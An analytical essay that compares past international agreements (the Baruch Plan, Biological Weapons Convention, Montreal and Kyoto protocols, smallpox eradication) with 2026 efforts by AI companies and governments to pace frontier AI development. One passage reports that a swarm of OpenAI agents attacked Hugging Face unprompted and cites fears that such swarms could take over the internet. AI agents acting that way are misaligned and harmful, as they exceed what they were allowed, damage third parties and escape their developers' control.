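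Each of the five cases below involves a danger that crossed borders and a formal plan for most of the world to deal with it. The cases can show how a premise fails, but not how often. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, warn that even the well-documented Baruch Plan is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. So they learn more from how people made decisions than from the result.

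### How often treaties work

Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada led a 2022 review of whether treaties achieve their aims. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, he recounts that his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. About 82 of them gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to his co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

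*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In these five fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because a country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs.

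Treaties negotiated in small groups (Poirier mentions fewer than about five countries) also seemed to do better. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from signing, much smaller ones from ratification, and none from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the attention surrounding negotiations may matter more than the legal obligation. Alternatively, governments may sign treaties when they have already decided to change course.

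This is a reason to be sceptical of a new security treaty without penalties, but we can't infer from the review how likely an AI treaty is to work. Governments choose which treaties to join, so members may behave well because they always intended to. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this selection bias is a problem, but argues that a treaty can attract willing countries and still constrain them.

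The team also compared very different outcomes by converting them to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its uncertainty. A small effect measured precisely can therefore score higher than a large one measured imprecisely. Trade produces plenty of good data, which may partly explain why trade treaties look so successful. The review excluded treaties between only two countries, so it provides little evidence about a deal between the United States and China. When nearly every country joins a treaty, as happened with the Montreal Protocol, researchers have hardly any non-members to compare with the members.

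### The Baruch Plan

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and many scientists expected an arms race unless an international body took control of atomic energy. In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer designed such a body in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so the body would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. It would spread these plants among countries so that none would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

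Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. President Truman had chosen Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch explained in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) that international ownership would simplify inspection. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors would know that any plant run by someone else was a violation. He also warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, so punishment had to be quick.

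Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that reversed the order, banning atomic weapons first and adding measures to ensure compliance only afterwards, according to OSTI's *International Control*.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who disarms first | The United States gives up its bombs once controls are working | The United States destroys its bombs within three months, and controls follow |
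| Inspection | An international authority runs dangerous plants and licenses and inspects the rest | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
| Punishment | No country can veto it | Each country punishes violations under its own laws, and the veto remains |

Either order would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium supplies early, while the United States kept its bombs and could still abandon the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, who said the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

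In his letter *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) urged Truman to offer a treaty with "a definite sequence of events". He also asked how Americans would feel if only Russia had the bomb and had air bases within a thousand miles of their coasts. But the deal was hard to divide into small, equal steps when only one side had the weapon.

The veto received more attention than it deserved. Wallace and other critics pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the rest could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the Commission adopted his plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect because the Soviet Union could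 still veto it in the Security Council.

Inspection was a harder problem because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit. The Soviets had reason to fear an attack, since several American generals and journalists were calling for a war to stop them from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

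Fearon and Powell's theory helps explain both the proposal and why the United States did not carry it out. A country about to lose its monopoly has a reason to attack while it still can. But war would have destroyed too much, and American officials didn't realise how quickly power was shifting. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the American public was tired of war, that the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe, and that officials expected the monopoly to last for years. It ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

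It is disputed whether the two governments shared an interest in international control. Some evidence suggests they did. Stalin agreed in December 1945 to set up the Commission, and influential Americans seriously considered giving up their monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents showing that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. If he meant it, mistrust and the quarrel over who should disarm first may have prevented a deal that both sides would have preferred to an arms race.

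The evidence on the other side is stronger. The historian David Holloway, who analyses the documents for the Wilson Center, warns that they don't show that Stalin wanted an agreement. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and proposing a reasonable alternative to Baruch's plan made political sense whether or not he wanted one. The Wilson Center article also reports that, forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have built the bomb whatever the negotiators offered. Many American officials thought the United States needed the bomb to defend Europe and could stay ahead in an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it.

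If they are right, the Baruch Plan is poor evidence that a shared interest can fail to produce cooperation, because the people in charge did not believe that mutual restraint, on any terms the other side might accept, was better than a race. Leaders won't cooperate because of an interest they don't recognise. The leaders may well have been wrong, since by 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them and each was much less safe than it had been in 1946.

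### The Biological Weapons Convention

At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* in February 1947, Gromyko argued that countries had already banned gas and germ warfare, so they could ban atomic weapons without waiting for a complete system of controls. The earlier ban covered only the use of such weapons in war. The closest thing to a test of Gromyko's approach is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed in 1972 and which also bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons.

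The Biological Weapons Convention allows microbes and toxins for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and it created no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they saw little military value in the weapons. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, without waiting for a treaty. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and it didn't want other countries to develop germ weapons as a cheap alternative. Restraint was therefore its best choice whatever the Soviet Union did.

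Soviet leaders, by contrast, set up Biopreparat around 1973, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines while developing weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. American and British intelligence learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

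The programme went largely undetected for about 16 years. With a detection delay that long, cooperation in the repeated game between two developers holds only if each side values every year at least 96% as much as the year before, and few governments are that patient.

Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union cheated. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the most thorough history of the programme, describe how leading biologists persuaded the government that their country was falling behind in genetics. A weapons programme brought these scientists money and influence. Many Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating. The historian Raymond Garthoff has suggested that the United States encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false information about a secret American programme. If he is right, this deception made an assurance problem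 worse. But better reassurance would have done little if the main motive was military or scientific ambition.

Inspections might not have been enough either. The same fermenters can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons, and staff can destroy a batch before inspectors arrive. Countries spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the system would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and defence research.

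### The Montreal and Kyoto protocols

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gases. Sandler (2017) finds them natural to compare because both protect global public goods, yet Montreal was effective and Kyoto was not. Free riding was possible in both cases, so that possibility alone can't explain why their results differed.

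A large part of the difference between the Montreal and Kyoto outcomes is that the two treaties offered the United States very different bargains. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares official estimates for Montreal with economists' estimates for Kyoto, both for the United States alone.

| | Benefit (billions of dollars) | Cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
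| Montreal, if every country took part | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal's cuts, if only the United States made them | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto | 12 | 325 |

The estimated benefits of protecting the ozone layer came mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so their size depends on some bold assumptions. But even if the estimates were ten times too high, the United States would have gained by acting alone. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged." The Kyoto estimates are more doubtful, because later research has often found greater damage from climate change. Still, American politicians in 1997 expected high costs right away and modest benefits only later.

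The main ozone-destroying chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. A few companies made most of them. The largest, DuPont, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and was well placed to sell substitutes. Governments first agreed to cut CFC production and use by half, then moved to a complete phase-out when substitutes proved cheaper than expected.

The treaty also made staying out less attractive. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later products containing them. The more countries joined, the more trade a non-member lost, so the incentive to join grew. Barrett recommends this kind of trade restriction against free riding, and members were willing to apply it because it protected their own producers.

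China and India still held back, since they wanted affordable refrigerators and had done little to cause the problem. Poorer countries already had an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to cover those countries' additional costs. It started with $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years. The treaty has now eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*.

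Violations were unusually easy to detect because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again. By 2019 they had traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Economists disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. Sandler and James Murdoch argued in 1997 that the early cuts were roughly what countries would have made voluntarily. This is plausible for the richest countries, which had the most to gain and could afford substitutes. It is less plausible for China and India, which joined only after the fund existed.

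The Kyoto Protocol had no trade restrictions, and there were no cheap substitutes for the activities that produced greenhouse gases. Making or transporting almost anything produced these gases, so a ban on trade in the goods involved would have stopped much of world trade, and nobody would have believed a threat to impose it. Industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no emissions limits.

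In July 1997, before negotiators met in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new commitments or seriously harmed the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol included such an exemption. In terms of Putnam's two-level game, no deal would have satisfied both the Senate and the developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush abandoned it in 2001.

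Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17% above it. The protocol's rules required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. But a country could avoid this penalty by withdrawing with a year's notice, and Canada announced in December 2011 that it would. Its environment minister said that staying in would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Leaving is still easy under Kyoto's successor, the Paris Agreement. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that an American withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

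All 36 countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto targets met them, counting the credits some of them bought. It's doubtful how much the treaty contributed, because the targets may have been easy to meet. Emissions in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed with their economies in the 1990s, before Kyoto existed, and much of western Europe wanted to cut emissions anyway.

### Smallpox eradication

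Smallpox was still killing about two million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The Soviet Union had proposed eradication in 1958 and donated hundreds of millions of doses of vaccine. An American, D. A. Henderson, led the campaign, and the United States supplied money, equipment and staff. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

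Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* treats smallpox eradication as a weakest-link problem, because the disease could spread again from any country that failed to stop it. Ethiopia's health ministry resisted the eradication campaign at first because it cared more about malaria. A refusal by even one country could have forced all the others to keep vaccinating forever.

Nobody profited from letting smallpox spread, and rich countries had good reason to help poor ones eradicate it. The eradication campaign cost about $300 million over more than a decade. The United States had been spending roughly $150 million a year on protecting itself from smallpox, which it no longer had, so it would have gained even if it had paid the entire bill. The affected countries ended up paying about two thirds. Countries still disagreed about who should pay, and the campaign's first budget passed by only two votes.

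Cheating was not a serious problem either. Smallpox causes an obvious rash and has no animal hosts, so health workers could find outbreaks and vaccinate the people around them. Rewards for reporting new cases helped find the last ones.

Historians disagree about who deserves credit for eradicating smallpox. Some emphasise Henderson and the superpowers, while Sanjoy Bhattacharya's work on India gives much more credit to local officials and health workers. His account matters for the last premise because an agreement in Geneva achieved nothing until thousands of people carried it out in villages.

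While Soviet factories were producing vaccine for the smallpox eradication campaign, the Soviet military was secretly developing the virus as a weapon, which became more dangerous as other countries stopped vaccinating. The Soviet Union benefited from eradication whatever the United States did, but it also thought a secret weapon would give it an advantage. A government's general attitude to its rivals is therefore a poor guide to whether it will cooperate on a particular problem.

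### Which cases resemble AI

The scores below are rough judgements about whether each premise held.

| Premise | Baruch Plan | Biological weapons | Montreal | Kyoto | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation paid each party | Probably not (disputed) | For the United States, but not in Soviet eyes | Yes, for poorer countries after the fund | Not in the Senate's view | Yes |
| No party gained by leaving it to others | No | No | Mostly, because of trade restrictions | No | Mostly |
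| Parties expected others to act | No | Partly (disputed) | Yes, increasingly | Partly | Mostly |
| Promises held | Never tested | No | Mostly | Not Canada's | Yes |
| Parties agreed on terms and carried them out | No | Agreed, but the Soviet Union cheated | Yes | Agreed, but the United States stayed out | Yes |
| Result | Arms race | Large secret programme | Near-complete phase-out | Little effect on world emissions | Eradication |

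AI has a few leading developers, as the CFC industry did, and most of them are in two countries, which should make a deal easier to negotiate and monitor. But DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, while several frontier AI developers have no other important business. The private gains at stake in AI are much closer in size to those at stake in the Kyoto Protocol than to those from CFCs. For governments that see AI as a source of military power, the atomic bomb is a closer comparison.

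AI is also changing faster than any of these technologies did. The ozone negotiators could begin with a 50% cut and tighten it over several years as they learned more. An AI agreement might have to work from the start, because a violator could gain a decisive lead within months. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from more, while there is no obvious point at which further progress in AI stops being useful.

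Some violations of an AI agreement would be harder to detect than others, depending on what it forbids. A small team improving algorithms, which is more like a weapons laboratory disguised as a vaccine factory, would be harder to detect than large data centres, which are more like Baruch's atomic plants in needing scarce materials and a lot of equipment.

Some differences from 1946 favour cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe note that today's great powers know more about each other, and that their relations are less zero-sum than US-Soviet relations were. Neither the United States nor China has as complete a monopoly on advanced AI as the United States had on the bomb, which could make it easier to design equal steps for both countries to take. But the worst dangers of AI are still predictions, whereas by 1946 the world had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima.

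A plan to slow AI development has more in common with the failures than with the successes, mainly because a party could gain so much by going ahead. Narrower plans, such as the joint safety research that Hinton predicts, can be more like smallpox eradication, because a country may benefit from sharing a safety method with its rivals, as the Soviet Union shared its vaccine. The Montreal Protocol is a useful precedent for slowing down only if someone can identify an AI equivalent of the cheap substitutes for CFCs, and what non-members would lose by staying out.

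## Apply the checks to the 2026 calls to slow AI development

The 2026 campaign to slow AI development had a well-known predecessor. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include every key developer and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

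No leading developer announced a pause in response. Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. So signing the letter was weak evidence of what a signatory would do, and a developer lost nothing by ignoring it.

It is also doubtful that the developers shared an interest in pausing in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down had made little sense then because nobody had a good answer to what they would do with the extra time. He argued that the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people in any significant way, and compared studying their alignment with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If other company leaders thought the same, the letter failed at the first premise, regardless of whether the developers could trust each other or enforce a pause.

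### Why four powerful people have not simply agreed

Grace (April 2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what exactly makes it so hard to agree not to build more dangerous AI. She named Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei as people who say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk while racing to build it. She thought that if the four discussed a joint pause and decided they wanted one, they would probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to police it. One of those people is China's leader, and Grace asked whether he is really beyond reason or incentives, or would build AI however dangerous it was to his own country.

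Grace's question is a fair challenge to anyone who treats coordination as impossible, since Olson's pessimism about large groups doesn't apply to four people. But her argument assumes that the four decide they want a mutual pause and that they could deliver one. People who replied to her post mostly disputed one of these assumptions.

One reply was that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis might keep their positions only as long as their companies make progress. Musk has more control over his company, but he too depends on capital from people who expect growth. On this view, Xi Jinping might find it easier to stop than any of them, because his position depends least on AI.

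Another reply was that leaders overestimate their own chances. Suppose two companies can share a market equally, which gives each 50, or race for all of it. A race has a 2% chance of ending in a disaster worth 0 to both, and otherwise the winner gets 100. If the companies are evenly matched, each can expect 49 from racing, so sharing is slightly better. But if each believes it would win 60% of the races that don't end in disaster, each expects 58.8 and both race, although they can't both be right. If the disaster were worth minus 1,000 instead, each overconfident company would expect only 38.8 from racing and would rather share. Overconfidence about winning therefore blocks a deal mainly when the leaders also think that disaster is unlikely or bearable.

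A leader might also think that a rival's system would almost certainly cause a disaster, while their own would have a 50% chance of causing one. That gives the leader a reason to race if the rival will build its system anyway, but not to refuse a pause that binds the rival too, since pausing would be safer than building either system. So this reply justifies refusing a pause only if the leader doesn't trust the rival to keep to it. Others suspected that the leaders don't believe their own warnings, or thought that the leaders would stop only once they felt afraid themselves.

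### From the employee statement to Anthropic's delay

The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was a smaller request than a pause. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow the whole frontier together. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

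These people are in a position to know, so their statement is good evidence that staff at rival companies see the race as a collective problem. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a slowdown, because someone can support creating a way to slow development without agreeing on when to use it.

Amodei went further on 12 September. In his essay he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be capable of taking over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

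1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support for pacing too, so all four people Grace had named now publicly backed it.

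President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, nevertheless proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips.

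Trump and Xi then held a two-day summit in Washington, which ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). They did agree on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

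Four days later Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) adds that later legislation remains possible. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres and said he would create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

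Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, so it may have counted as the exchange due by November. AsiaOne mentions no separate session, but one may still have taken place. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

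Some developers did slow down, each by its own decision. OpenAI paused training in August and September. On 30 November Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, moved from November to January, and that Anthropic will delay it further if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models.

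Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It had begun working with embedded evaluators. Meanwhile, other companies continued developing AI. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large advance in its Gemini model.

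These steps differ a great deal in how much they bind anyone.

| Kind of step | Examples from 2026 | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and endorsements | The employee statement, Amodei's essays, support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk | Nobody has to, since they require no action |
| Acts by one company | OpenAI's training pauses, Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | That company |
| Voluntary joint pledges | The White House accord, the US-China incident channel, the agreement on military decisions | Any party |
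| Binding joint limits on pace | None of these events | |

Most of the diplomacy went into the pledges in the third row, and none of them limits how fast anyone develops AI. A company could comply fully with the accord while training larger models than ever. The acts that slowed something down are all in the second row.

### Which obstacle does the evidence support?

The obstacle with the strongest evidence is disagreement about whether slowing down is worth it, especially between the company leaders and the American president. Competition law has the second-strongest evidence. This ranking is an inference from public statements and conduct, and private negotiations could change it.

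Trump's position was consistent throughout the autumn. He told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said American companies needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Either the administration thinks the risk of losing control is small, or it thinks falling behind China would be worse. In both cases, racing looks like its best choice whatever China does, so reassurance from Beijing would not lead it to slow down.

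The company leaders don't clearly agree either. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down while the United States keeps its lead. Grace was asking about a different outcome, a mutual pause that included China. Someone who supports "pacing" could mean either of these, or a delay of a few weeks.

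Xi's public position was friendlier to coordination. In Shenzhen he said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This gives only a little support to Grace's suspicion that China's leader is not the insurmountable obstacle people assume, because a country that is behind has much to gain from rules that slow the country ahead, and Xi committed to nothing specific.

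**Free riding** has less evidence to support it. Anthropic's delay gives its rivals time to catch up, and they may also be able to use what it learns about alignment. But nothing they have done shows that they are doing less safety work because Anthropic is doing more, and OpenAI's own pauses came before Anthropic's delay.

Amodei also describes what Olson would have called a selective incentive. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A developer that neglects safety therefore loses recruits, and it bears that loss alone. The account is plausible, though Amodei has a strong interest in believing it. The incentive probably works best for practices that candidates can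 see and that place little burden on the company. If a company lets a rival overtake it, it may lose more recruits than it gains. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

**Distrust** matters more between governments than between American companies. The employee statement and the endorsements have made the chief executives' concern common knowledge, but a company can still doubt that its rivals would accept the same limits. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which shows what such a mistake could cost. If a company is three months ahead and its research stands still while it waits, it loses this much of its lead:

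| Delay | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% |
| Six weeks | 46% |
| 60 days | 66% |
| 90 days | 99% |

A waiting period sets a company back less than the table suggests, because the company can keep doing research with its older models. Still, the table may explain why Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait by itself while asking Congress to consider 60 to 90 days for everybody. The company does as much as it can sustain alone and wants a law to require the rest. That would make sense in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, so we can't infer from it which one Anthropic is in.

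The United States and China plainly distrust each other. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the summit as taking place amid a scandal in which the head of the chip company Nvidia resigned over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. But distrust can explain a failed attempt at mutual restraint only if someone makes the attempt, and the American government did not propose a joint limit on the pace of AI development.

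The same reasoning applies to **weak promises**. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord "does not create legally binding rules", and Anthropic can shorten its delay whenever it likes. These would be serious weaknesses in a slowdown agreement, but they have mattered little so far because there is no joint promise about pace. Embedded evaluators are the most useful preparation for such a promise. Amodei calls them the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable and compares them with the supervisors who work inside some banks.

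**Disputed terms** appear where the proposals become specific. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The pacing part would block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Someone would have to choose those thresholds, and a developer strong in one capability would want the limit on another. Who makes the rules is also disputed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, while policymakers in Washington have been arguing over whether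 federal law should override state rules.

Chips are the hardest question in coordinating with China. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls in place while it seeks coordination, and the government left them out of its September proposal. Keeping chips out of the talks made it easier to agree on an incident channel, which requires little of either side, but it also left the United States with less to offer China in return for real limits.

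### Competition law and investors

**Law** better explains what the American companies have and haven't done. An agreement between competitors to slow down could count as a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. A 2026 antitrust suit alleges an agreement to slow down. The allegation isn't evidence that one existed, but the suit gives companies another reason for caution.

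This would explain why every real slowdown in 2026 came from a single company acting alone. A company can delay its own model for any reason, but if it agrees with a competitor on how long to delay, both may be liable. Even a public offer to slow down if others do could attract a regulator's attention.

Competition law is only part of the explanation, though. On 29 September the leaders of six AI companies met the president. The American competition authorities could have lowered the legal risk by telling the companies that they didn't intend to challenge a proposed arrangement, although private plaintiffs could still have sued. The president could also have asked Congress to impose the same delay on everyone, which would have required no agreement between companies. The meeting instead produced a voluntary accord on controls and audits. It seems likely that competition law stops the companies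 from acting together without the government, and that the government has not wanted to help them slow down.

OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also leaves the decision to government. It argues that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation, and that democratic governments should set the rules. The principle is easy to defend, but it lets a company favour pacing in general and keep developing AI until a government acts.

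The reaction of **investors** seems to count against the view that shareholders would punish any slowdown. Anthropic had been listed on the stock exchange for less than two weeks when it announced its delay, and its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But investors may have been reacting to unconfirmed rumours over the weekend, dismissed by some experts, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. A six-week delay to a future model also matters little to a company with several models on sale. The rise in the share price is therefore weak evidence of how investors would respond to a year-long slowdown, and the argument that chief executives have only borrowed their power remains untested.

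### Other ways to read the record

Coordination may be under way, and it may be too early to call it a failure. In only twelve weeks between Amodei's first essay and early December, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel and a principle for military AI, six companies signed an accord, and evaluators began work inside Anthropic. By comparison, the earlier agreement to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons took nearly a year to negotiate. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Lotz points out that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift while calls for restrictions on AI are growing.

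The argument for starting with easy matters is sound. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that the two governments might begin with agricultural trade because early results would build trust for harder subjects. Incident alerts could build trust on AI in the same way, but only if the governments use them. If China promptly reported an embarrassing accident, for example, American officials would learn something about its intentions.

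Amodei thought that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and the twelve weeks that have passed are between a quarter and nearly half of that time. The record is equally consistent with slow progress towards coordination and with a stalemate. A law that includes Amodei's speed limit, or a discussion of pace at the Miami summit, would make slow progress look more likely. A stalemate will look more likely if the accord remains voluntary and Anthropic starts training in January without any competitor having matched its delay.

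A more cynical reading is that the calls to slow down serve commercial ends. Warnings about a product's power advertise it, and established companies can afford audits that would burden a newcomer. Amodei mentions that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. Some of Anthropic's former allies also doubt its safety record. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

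The delay alone can't settle this, because outsiders can measure little of what Anthropic lost by it. Moving more than 100 people away from building models is harder to explain as publicity, especially since they include senior leaders whom competitors would gladly hire. The employee statement is even harder to explain that way, because employees of companies with opposing commercial interests signed it.

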